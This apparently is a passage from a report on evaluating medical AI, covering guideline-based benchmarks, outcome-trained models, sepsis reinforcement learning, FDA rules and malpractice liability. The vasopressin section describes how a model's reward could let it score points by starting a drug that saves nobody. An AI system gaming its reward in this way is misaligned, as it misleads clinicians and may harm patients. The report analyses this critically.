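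Benchmarks can also score the same advice differently. Ahmed and colleagues' list of recommendations that panels have withdrawn or narrowed includes routine beta-blockers after a heart attack for patients whose hearts pump normally. The 2025 American guideline still recommends starting the drug. Advice to leave it out could therefore gain a point on a test of reversals but lose a point on a test built from that guideline.

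Researchers could partly fix this by saving a model's answers and scoring them again after the next revision. They may also be able to run a similar test now with an older model. Llama 3.1's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, so they could ask it, without search tools, which recommendations it doubts and compare its answers with what guideline panels have reversed since then. They should also have the model rate its confidence, because a model that doubted every recommendation would catch every reversal.

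### Can models predict reversals?

No published benchmark seems to test whether models can predict which established practices will fail their next trial. The closest tests cover clinical trials in general, and their results are mixed.

*CT Open* (2026) describes a live competition to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. Each round lasts three months and counts only trials whose results first became public during the round, so a model can't score by remembering the answer. Language models struggled. Most company-run trials test new treatments, though, and a model might do better or worse on practices that doctors have used for decades.

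A language model's forecasts of past trials look better than they should if its training data covered those trials. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) addresses this problem in an audit of language models' forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The problem would also affect a test on past reversals, because CAST, the Women's Health Initiative and COURAGE are among the most discussed trials in medicine, and any large model's training data will include their results.

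Results from economics are more encouraging. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had models predict experimental results from preregistered plans, and concludes that such forecasts could greatly improve decisions. The study used only papers released after the models' cut-off dates, searched for earlier disclosures of the results, and asked the models to report any results they had memorized. These checks can't completely rule out that the models had already seen the results. Economics experiments also differ from drug trials, where an unexpected side effect can decide the outcome.

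*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers can recover the strength of evidence from a model's internal activity, but not from the grades it outputs when prompted. If that holds up, the internal signal might flag doubtful recommendations better than those grades do.

A proper test of whether models can predict reversals would take established practices with trials under way, record the probability each model gives that the practice will fail, and compare those probabilities with the results. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and anything else as 0, so lower is better. In Herrera-Perez and colleagues' review, 24% of trials of established practices ended in a reversal. If that rate continued, a forecaster with no medical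 knowledge could score about 0.18 (0.24 × 0.76) by answering 24% every time. A model would have to score lower than that before its prediction that a particular guideline recommendation will fail deserved much weight.

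## Systems trained on patient outcomes instead of expert agreement

A model scored against guidelines gets no credit for advising against a practice before the guideline panel does. Developers could avoid this problem by training models on records of patient outcomes. Such a model might reveal that a recommended treatment does nothing years before a panel revises its advice, or detect signs of disease that experts have overlooked. But the records show only how patients fared under the treatments their doctors chose, and a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how the same patients would fare under each option.

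### The number missing from the records

A system trained on outcomes can calculate the first of these quantities, but a doctor needs the second:

- the average outcome among patients who received a treatment;
- the average outcome if everyone like them had received it.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, write Y_t for the outcome a patient would have if someone set the treatment to t. For patients with recorded characteristics X, the first quantity is then E[Y | T = t, X] and the second is E[Y_t | X], where E means the average and T is the treatment the patient actually received.

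The two are equal if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how they would fare on it. Randomization ensures this, apart from chance. Without randomization, the records have to contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Some patients with each set of characteristics must also have received the treatment, or there are no outcomes to average.

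The second quantity has two parts:

average if everyone received it = (share who received it × their average) + (share who did not × the average they would have had with it)

The records supply everything needed to calculate mortality if everyone were treated, except how many of the untreated patients would have died with treatment. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records. Doctors gave 60 of them a drug, and 6 died (10%). They withheld it from the other 40, who looked frail at the bedside, and 12 died (30%). If the drug does nothing, those 12 would have died with it too, and giving it to everyone would have led to 18% mortality (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%). A system that compares 10% with 30% would wrongly conclude that the drug prevents two thirds of deaths.

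Hormone therapy shows how serious this error can be. In records from before the Women's Health Initiative, hormone users had fewer heart attacks than other women. A system trained on those records would probably have recommended hormones to prevent heart disease, as many doctors did. Developers could have adjusted for wealth and healthy habits, but medical records seldom contain much about either. The system's advice would also have seemed to confirm the doctors' view independently, although both came from the same kind of data.

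Experts can agree on something false. Training on outcome data avoids that problem, but the data can still be confounded. Confounding matters less when a system only has to detect an existing problem, as in two of the best examples of outcome training.

### Knee pain that radiologists' grades missed

Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. The grades are a poor guide to pain. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse for pain than other patients on a standard questionnaire, and differences in the grades accounted for only 9% of that gap. Either much of the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades didn't measure something in the knee that was causing it.

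In 2021 researchers tested this by training a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from the study to predict how much pain patients had reported in each knee, instead of the radiologist's grade. In 1,295 other patients, the network's predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). A network that reproduced the radiologists' grades perfectly would have accounted for only 9%.

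The results depended on which patients were in the training data as well as on the label. Networks trained on a racially mixed group accounted for 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on the same number of X-rays but no Black patients. The main network explained only 16% of the overall variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

The result could affect who gets a knee replacement. If surgeons considered patients who had both severe pain and a severe grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. If they used the network's score instead of the grade, 22% would. But these figures don't show whether the extra patients would benefit from surgery, and the researchers knew of no trial showing that the benefit depends on how the X-ray looks.

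The network may also have picked up something other than disease. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes models, trained on X-rays from the same study, that "predicted" whether people avoided beer or refried beans, partly by recognizing differences between X-ray machines and clinics. The 2021 team had looked for such shortcuts and found no sign that their network depended on image artifacts or on a single clinic. That is reassuring, but when the Dartmouth researchers blocked one shortcut, their models learned another.

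Testing on X-rays from elsewhere would be a better check, but it is still uncommon in this field. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review, covers 33 studies of models that predict whether knee arthritis will get worse. Of these studies, 97% trained their models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and only 27% tested them on outside data.

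The review also shows that some outcomes make bad labels. Models that predicted surgery had the highest scores, but who has surgery depends partly on access to care. In the 2021 study, Black patients had 22% lower odds of knee surgery than other patients. A system trained to predict surgery could therefore underestimate how much Black patients need it.

### Heart attacks without the standard sign

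When an artery to the heart is completely blocked, doctors need to reopen it quickly. They usually decide whom to rush to the catheterization laboratory by looking for ST elevation, a raised segment in the electrocardiogram (ECG). According to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, about 30% of patients with such a blockage don't have ST elevation.

A neural network called Queen of Hearts was trained on labels for blocked arteries rather than on the ST-elevation criteria. The labels came mainly from angiograms, which are X-rays of the arteries. A blockage is a finding, not a patient outcome, but it doesn't depend on rules for reading ECGs. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a 2026 review, reports that in the original test on 2,222 patients, the network detected 80.6% of blockages, compared with 73.0% for ECG specialists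 and 32.5% for the ST-elevation criteria.

Of every 1,000 cases like those in the test, 216 would involve a blockage. The network would find about 104 more of these blockages than the ST-elevation criteria, but would also raise about 31 more false alarms. If a benchmark used the criteria as its answer key, most of the 104 would count as errors.

Later studies mostly support the network, but its sensitivity varies widely with the patients.

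| Patients | Number | Blockages or heart attacks found by the network | Found by usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2,222 | 80.6% | 32.5% |
| Chest pain, Swedish emergency departments | 24,511 | 52% | 23% |
| Emergency activations, three US centers | 1,032 | 92% | 71% |
| Emergency activations, US registry | 2,523 | 93.8% | Not reported |

The Swedish study, *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, comes closest to everyday use because it included consecutive patients with chest pain, only 1.9% of whom had a blockage. About half of the network's alarms were correct, compared with 17% of those from the standard criteria, but the network missed nearly half of the blockages. The study left out patients whom ambulances took straight to the coronary unit, who were probably the easiest to recognize.

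The two American studies included only patients whom doctors already suspected of having a major heart attack. They can show whether the network avoids unnecessary emergency procedures, but not how many blockages doctors and the network both missed in patients who never reached the laboratory. In the three-center study, described in *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*, the network would have cut false activations from 42% to 8%. In the registry study, *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, the network correctly cleared 79.7% of patients who had no heart attack.

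The labels also still depend partly on experts, who helped decide which patients in the Swedish study had a blockage. A better detector doesn't automatically help patients. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* acknowledges this, describing its favorable results as a step in validation rather than proof of clinical benefit.

### The AI Clinician

Choosing treatments from past records is much harder than detecting disease. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) introduced the best-known attempt, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors disagree about both, and guidelines give only general advice.

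The researchers used reinforcement learning, but the system never treated anyone during training. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American hospital, in four steps:

1. The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour periods, covering up to 72 hours, and described each period with 48 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results.
2. An algorithm grouped similar periods into 750 patient "states". The researchers sorted treatments into 25 combinations, from five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.
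3. They estimated from the records how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment, and gave points for survival to 90 days and a penalty for death.
4. A second algorithm worked out which treatment in each state led to the highest expected score. These choices make up the system's "policy".

Rewarding survival was a sensible choice. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues point out that treatments can improve surrogate outcomes such as blood pressure or urine output but worsen long-term survival.

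The team then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients who had received the doses it recommended.

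Taken literally, the gap between 56.9 and 84.5 would mean that better dosing could prevent more than half of the deaths. That is hard to believe, because the same paper describes 10 to 15 years of failed attempts to lower sepsis mortality with new treatments.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

The estimate came from off-policy evaluation, which uses data from patients treated one way to judge another way of treating them. The 2018 paper used a version called weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations.

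Very few patients may have received the recommended treatment at every step. If doctors chose it half the time, independently at each step, one patient in 16,384 (2¹⁴) would receive it throughout 14 steps, which is about the average in the training records. That would be about five of the 79,073 patients in the test. The actual method can also use partial matches, but it has little relevant data when courses of treatment are long.

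The patients whose treatment matched a policy's recommendations may also be unusual. Jeter and colleagues, early critics of the AI Clinician, found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method scores this policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest patients. They added that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

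This is a fair defense of the AI Clinician against that particular charge, but it also means admitting that the scoring method can rank an absurd policy above real doctors. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) makes a similar point about withholding treatment from critically ill patients. Doctors almost never do that, so the deaths it would cause are missing from the records, and a policy of withholding treatment could get a very high score. The paper avoids off-policy evaluation entirely.

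Another problem is that the algorithm searches for the treatment with the best record, and rarely used treatments can have excellent records by luck. If five patients each have an 80% chance of survival, all five will survive about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With several rarely used treatments to choose from, at least one is likely to have a perfect record. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarizes the criticism that such systems might therefore recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients.

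Komorowski and colleagues limited the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors had used reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

They also reported that simulated patients, treated as doctors had treated the real ones, died at almost exactly the real rate (22.47% against 22.5%). This shows the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' choices, but it doesn't test the model's predictions about different choices. For those predictions to be reliable, the 48 variables would have to capture why the doctors treated patients as they did.

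Jeter and colleagues' work has weaknesses too. They used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors, and built their own model instead of rerunning the original. The AI Clinician's developers never claimed it was ready for patients, and in their reply they called it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

Later systems used more advanced methods but did not solve the evaluation problem. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presents AI Clinician II, which again was assessed by off-policy evaluation and scored better than both doctors and the original AI Clinician. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) concludes that reliable benchmarks for these systems "remain elusive".

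### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually give patients in septic shock the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and may add a second drug, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning model on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then applied the model to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

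The model would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, whereas doctors did so in 31%. It would also have started it earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors. When doctors' decisions matched the model's, patients had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This resembles the SEP-1 studies, except that it measures agreement with a model instead of compliance with a bundle, and it has the same weakness. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for many changes in the patients' condition, but their data did not include the source of infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC'S of AI* that information on antibiotics was also missing.

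The researchers calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away a result. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the usual method takes the square root of the odds ratio (inverted if it is below 1) to approximate a risk ratio, R, and then calculates:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

An odds ratio of 0.81 gives R ≈ 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46. A factor that raised both the chance of matching the model and the chance of survival by 46% could account for the whole association. By the same formula, a factor that raised both by about 27% would be enough to make the result statistically inconclusive. Prompt antibiotics from an attentive team could plausibly have an effect of that size.

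The result also depended on the researchers' settings. It lost statistical significance when the model made decisions every two hours instead of every hour, or when the researchers weighted the parts of the reward equally. Placing slightly less weight on distant rewards moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).

The reward may have pushed the model toward vasopressin. Murray and colleagues report that the model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so small rewards accumulated over many hours could outweigh the penalty for a death. Randomized trials show that drugs of this type reduce the need for norepinephrine and similar drugs, but their effect on mortality is uncertain (relative risk 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). A model could therefore gain points by starting vasopressin even if the drug saved nobody. The reward wouldn't explain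 the lower mortality among matching patients, which the researchers measured directly, but confounding might.

The study also doesn't show that the model is better than the guideline. One of the simple rules used for comparison was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine passed 0.7, but guidelines suggest starting at about 0.25 to 0.50, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review. Murray and colleagues thought 0.25 would have been a more relevant comparison.

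*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes an ongoing randomized trial of starting vasopressin earlier. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between starting it at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and starting it at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial doesn't use the model, but if the lower threshold doesn't reduce deaths, the model's advice to start early will be much harder to defend.

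### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A system that only predicts outcomes can still cause harm if doctors use its predictions to decide whom to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse outlook, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would have helped.

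The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group.

| Tumor | Predicted survival | Actual survival when everyone had radiotherapy | Actual survival once only slow-growing tumors are treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's score on a common measure of accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.71. This measure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. If the hospital retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict an even higher risk of death for patients with fast-growing tumors, which would seem to justify withholding treatment from them.

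The hospital could notice that only 20% of patients survived when the model had predicted 40%, but a helpful model can fail the same check. If doctors gave extra care to patients with poor predictions and saved some of them, survival would be higher than predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that predictions can match results both before and after a hospital starts using a model only if the model did not change outcomes, either because doctors treat the same patients as before or because the treatment has no effect on those for whom the decision changed.

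The proof assumes a single yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs. But the underlying practice is real, as doctors developed the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment expected to be futile.

### Trials that measured what happened to patients

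van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing clinicians to work with or without a model and comparing their patients' outcomes.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result so far. In this trial, software used patients' ECGs to warn doctors about those at high risk, and the warnings lowered 90-day mortality by 0.7 percentage points. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the true benefit could be very small.

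Mortality fell mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), as expected if the alerts caused the reduction. If all of the benefit went to that group, which made up about a tenth of patients, its mortality would have fallen by about 7 percentage points. An effect that large is much easier to detect than the diluted effects in most trials of decision support.

The alert identified patients who needed attention and left the treatment to their doctors. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but Lin and colleagues could not say exactly what saved lives. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the other group. That difference, probably about 2 deaths against 19, looks too large. Several of the researchers may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the software.

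Other trials have been less successful. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found no other randomized trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. In a 2025 trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, software checked hospital patients' ECGs for signs of a weak heart. Doctors ordered a heart ultrasound for 17.1% of patients in the software group and 17.3% in the other group. Mortality was also about the same (4.3% and 4.5%), which is unsurprising given how little doctors' decisions changed.

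*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 review, found that AI often improved detection but had modest effects on outcomes such as mortality. It also shows how confounding can affect results even in a randomized trial. In an English study of 23,745 people, software selected those at high risk of an irregular heartbeat for testing. Doctors diagnosed the condition or a related one in 5.63% of high-risk people in the software group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. People who turn up for a test may be more likely to have symptoms, so comparing only them with the whole control group loses the protection of randomization.

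Queen of Hearts is also being tested in a trial, DIFOCCULT-3, which began recruiting in October 2024. The trial was designed to randomize 6,000 patients at 18 Turkish sites and compare deaths and hospital readmissions after a year. Results are expected in 2026 and should show whether finding more blocked arteries also helps patients live longer or stay out of hospital.

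## Legal rules and juror experiments: what they reward

American law seldom requires developers to run trials that measure patient outcomes. Device regulation determines what a developer must show before selling decision support, and malpractice law affects whether doctors are willing to follow advice that departs from a guideline. Both tend to make agreement with guidelines the safer choice.

### When decision support counts as a medical device

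The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States and reviews many of them before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption, although the guidance is not legally binding. Software is exempt if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as ECGs.
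2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record, published studies or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Queen of Hearts, the network that detects blocked arteries, fails the first criterion because it analyzes ECGs. A sepsis alarm fails the third and fourth because its alerts direct doctors to act and leave them little time to check the reasons for an alert. But a program that matches heart failure patients to the treatment options in a guideline can be exempt.

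Guidelines make the criteria easier to meet. FDA wants software to use information supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and authoritative consensus documents. A doctor can also check a guideline that has a date or version number, which helps with the fourth criterion.

However, software does not have to agree with a guideline to be exempt. One of FDA's examples of exempt software ranks cancer drugs by their results in clinical studies, and gives the doctor the full reports and a summary of each study's strength. A similar program for depression counts as a device because it doesn't provide the full reports. Software could therefore advise against a beta-blocker after a heart attack, cite the 2025 pooled analysis and still qualify. A model that found the same pattern in hospital records would be harder to exempt, because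 its developer would have no accepted source to show the doctor.

The exemption also doesn't depend on whether the guideline is right. The FDA lists reminders based on practice guidelines among its examples of exempt software. If the current rules had applied in 2009, a program that advised doctors to start beta-blockers before surgery could have reached hospitals without FDA review. The POISE trial had linked the practice to extra deaths a year earlier.

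### What changed in January 2026

Under FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance went beyond the statute and held back innovation. FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new one with a minor correction on January 29.

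FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such software still fails the third criterion. FDA is choosing not to regulate it and could change its mind. The agency also takes this approach to some risk scores, and it now accepts less detailed explanations of how software works. Gonzalez and Newberger, whose blog invites companies to seek their advice, welcomed much of this but questioned whether FDA had put innovation ahead of patient safety. FDA made the changes without asking for public comment.

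The leniency toward single recommendations may favor guideline-concordance. According to the National Law Review, the guidance does not explain how FDA will decide that only one option is appropriate. A developer whose software recommends only starting the beta-blocker can cite the Class 1 recommendation, but one whose software recommends only leaving it out has to explain why a major guideline recommends the opposite. The second developer would be safer listing both options with the evidence for each, which would probably serve doctors better too.

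The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software that shows its reasoning. Under Rule 11 of its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in at least class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An outside body must assess these devices before they can be sold. Developers must supply a clinical evaluation, but not necessarily a randomized trial.

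### Liability for following or rejecting AI advice

To win a malpractice case, an injured patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the legal standard of care and caused the injury. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through eight scenarios, which vary by whether an AI system's advice is standard, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows it. The patient is injured in the four scenarios where the doctor follows wrong advice or rejects right advice.

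AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarizes Price and colleagues' conclusion that doctors face liability only if they depart from the standard of care and an injury results. Doctors are therefore safest using AI as a "confirmatory tool", which discourages them from using it to improve on standard care. Price and colleagues expected the law to change, though. According to HealthExec, they thought courts would probably accept reliance on AI as a defense for nonstandard care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting AI advice.

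### What mock jurors thought

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how American adults judge the four scenarios that end in injury. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 milligrams every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 milligrams). The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded 704 of the 2,060 people who finished the survey, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, but including everyone did not change the results.

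Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. The table compares the average ratings with Price and colleagues' analysis. A higher rating means that participants judged the decision more reasonable, and so implies less risk of liability.

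| AI's advice and doctor's response | Treatment given | Liable, according to Price and colleagues | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
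| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

Americans in 2020 rated accepting nonstandard AI advice slightly above rejecting it. If jurors cared only about standard care, as Price and colleagues' analysis implies, the two "No" rows, in which the doctor gave standard care, would have the highest ratings. For the same treatment, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points (5.77 against 4.55 for the standard dose, and 5.09 against 3.87 for the nonstandard one). Giving standard care raised it by only 0.68.

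Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The pattern is the same, but the effects are less than half as large, at 0.42 points for the AI's support and 0.29 for standard care. The difference may be due to changes in public attitudes to AI or to the slightly different wording of the question. In all three of the newer groups, participants rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally.

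Given these results, an AI system that always matches the guideline may add to the legal risk of doctors who have good reasons to depart from it. For example, a doctor who has read the 2025 analysis might leave out the beta-blocker, and the patient might then have another heart attack. If the hospital's AI system had recommended the drug, as the guideline does, the doctor would have rejected standard advice, which Americans rated lowest in both experiments. If the system had advised against the drug because of the new evidence, the doctor would have accepted nonstandard advice and received a better rating.

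The experiments can't show how large that effect would be in court. They used one scenario, in which the nonstandard dose was five times the usual one, and had no comparison group without AI. Participants didn't deliberate with other jurors or hear expert witnesses, although testimony about new trials could matter a great deal to a doctor who relied on those trials. Most malpractice cases also settle before a jury hears them. Details of the setting may matter too. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 study in which the way a radiologist worked with AI affected how mock jurors saw the radiologist's liability.

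Real cases are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites a report that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

### The 2024 restatement of malpractice law

Traditionally, American doctors met the standard of care by doing what other doctors customarily did. A Wisconsin court ruled that such care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective", and the state's supreme court upheld the decision in 2017. In 2024 the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, law professors and lawyers, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. Courts often cite restatements, which summarize and sometimes modernize the law, but don't have to follow them.

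Section 5 of the restatement defines reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers in the same or similar circumstances". Those circumstances include the state of medical knowledge at the time, according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025). Custom still counts as evidence, but a common practice may not be competent. The change is smaller than it sounds because about 40% of states already used reasonable-care language by 2000, according to Peters's *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024). Peters advised the drafters and strongly supports the new definition.

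Under Section 6(b), following a relevant and authoritative guideline can be enough for a jury to find that a doctor's care was acceptable. But a patient can't prove negligence just by showing that the doctor departed from one.

Hall (2026), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, gives the example of a doctor who tells a low-risk patient that she doesn't need a yearly mammogram. Twenty months after her last one, she learns that she has advanced breast cancer. The doctor can rely on the US Preventive Services Task Force's recommendation of screening every two years. The patient can cite the American Cancer Society's recommendation of yearly screening, but she also needs an expert to testify that the doctor's care was substandard. Hall, who helped write the restatement, argues that this difference is logical because medicine often has several acceptable approaches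 and a doctor needs to have followed only one, so departing from another is weak evidence of substandard care.

The restatement would help a doctor who leaves out the beta-blocker. The patient could not win on the guideline alone, and the doctor's expert could argue that competent cardiologists who know the 2025 analysis would do the same. But a doctor who prescribes the drug and harms a patient would still be in a stronger position, because the guideline could support the defense.

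Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, object that section 6(b) lets doctors use guidelines in their defense without giving patients a matching way to use them against doctors. They add that guidelines vary in quality, often conflict, and sometimes reflect their authors' interests. Both are prominent plaintiffs' lawyers, so they have a stake in the question. Hall replies that the alternative is an expert picked and paid by one side, who may rely on little more than personal experience. This is a good reason to prefer guidelines to custom or a lone expert, but not to a large randomized trial.

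The restatement's practical effect is still uncertain. The official text had not appeared when Hall wrote in February 2026, and each state's courts will decide whether to adopt it. *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court cited the restatement that March, but in a free-speech case.

### Protecting patients or protecting mistakes

These rules can be read as protecting patients from unproven advice, which can be dangerous, as the harmful recommendations from Penda's AI tool showed. If doctors risk a lawsuit when they follow strange advice, they have a reason to ask for evidence first. Guidelines can also protect doctors who are ahead of custom. Hall cites a trial in which a jury rejected several national guidelines that urged caution about a blood test for prostate cancer. Stronger legal protection for following guidelines might have helped the doctor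 in that case resist the pressure to test everyone.

The other reading is that the rules make it safer for doctors to follow common practice even when it is wrong. University doctors have often told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" and use discredited practices than to depart from them. Peters also recalls that oncologists were once so sure of radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer, that they prevented trials of it for decades.

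A doctor's legal risk depends on how often patients come to harm and how often harm leads to liability. Suppose that a guideline treatment harms 10 of every 1,000 patients and an alternative harms 6. If doctors are liable for 2% of injuries when they follow the guideline and 5% when they depart from it, the expected number of successful claims is:

- following the guideline: 10 × 0.02 = 0.2
- departing from it: 6 × 0.05 = 0.3

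The alternative prevents 4 injuries but raises the doctor's legal risk by half. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real percentages for AI advice.

The protective reading is more convincing when advice has no good evidence behind it, such as an unexplained dose from a model trained on hospital records. It is much weaker when large trials contradict the guideline. FDA's acceptance of published studies and the restatement's attention to current knowledge both leave room for advice based on those trials, but doctors and developers have to justify departing from the guideline and seldom have to justify following it.

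### The proposal to regulate by patient outcomes

In *Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Health Care by Prioritizing Patient Outcomes* (2024), Ayers and colleagues argued that regulators should instead judge medical AI mainly by whether patients do better. Under such a rule, a developer could not win approval for insulin software just by showing that it kept blood sugar within a guideline's recommended range. Regulators would apply the same test to systems that departed from a guideline as to those that followed it.

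The main practical difficulty is trial size. A trial of a primary care tool like Kenya's AI Consult could need more than 100,000 patients. Few developers could pay for that, and a strict rule might keep useful, low-risk tools off the market. Software also changes faster than trials can finish. The Kenyan results on GPT-4o appeared almost a year after the last patients enrolled, and by then OpenAI had released several newer models. Regulators would have to decide how much a system can change before it needs another trial.

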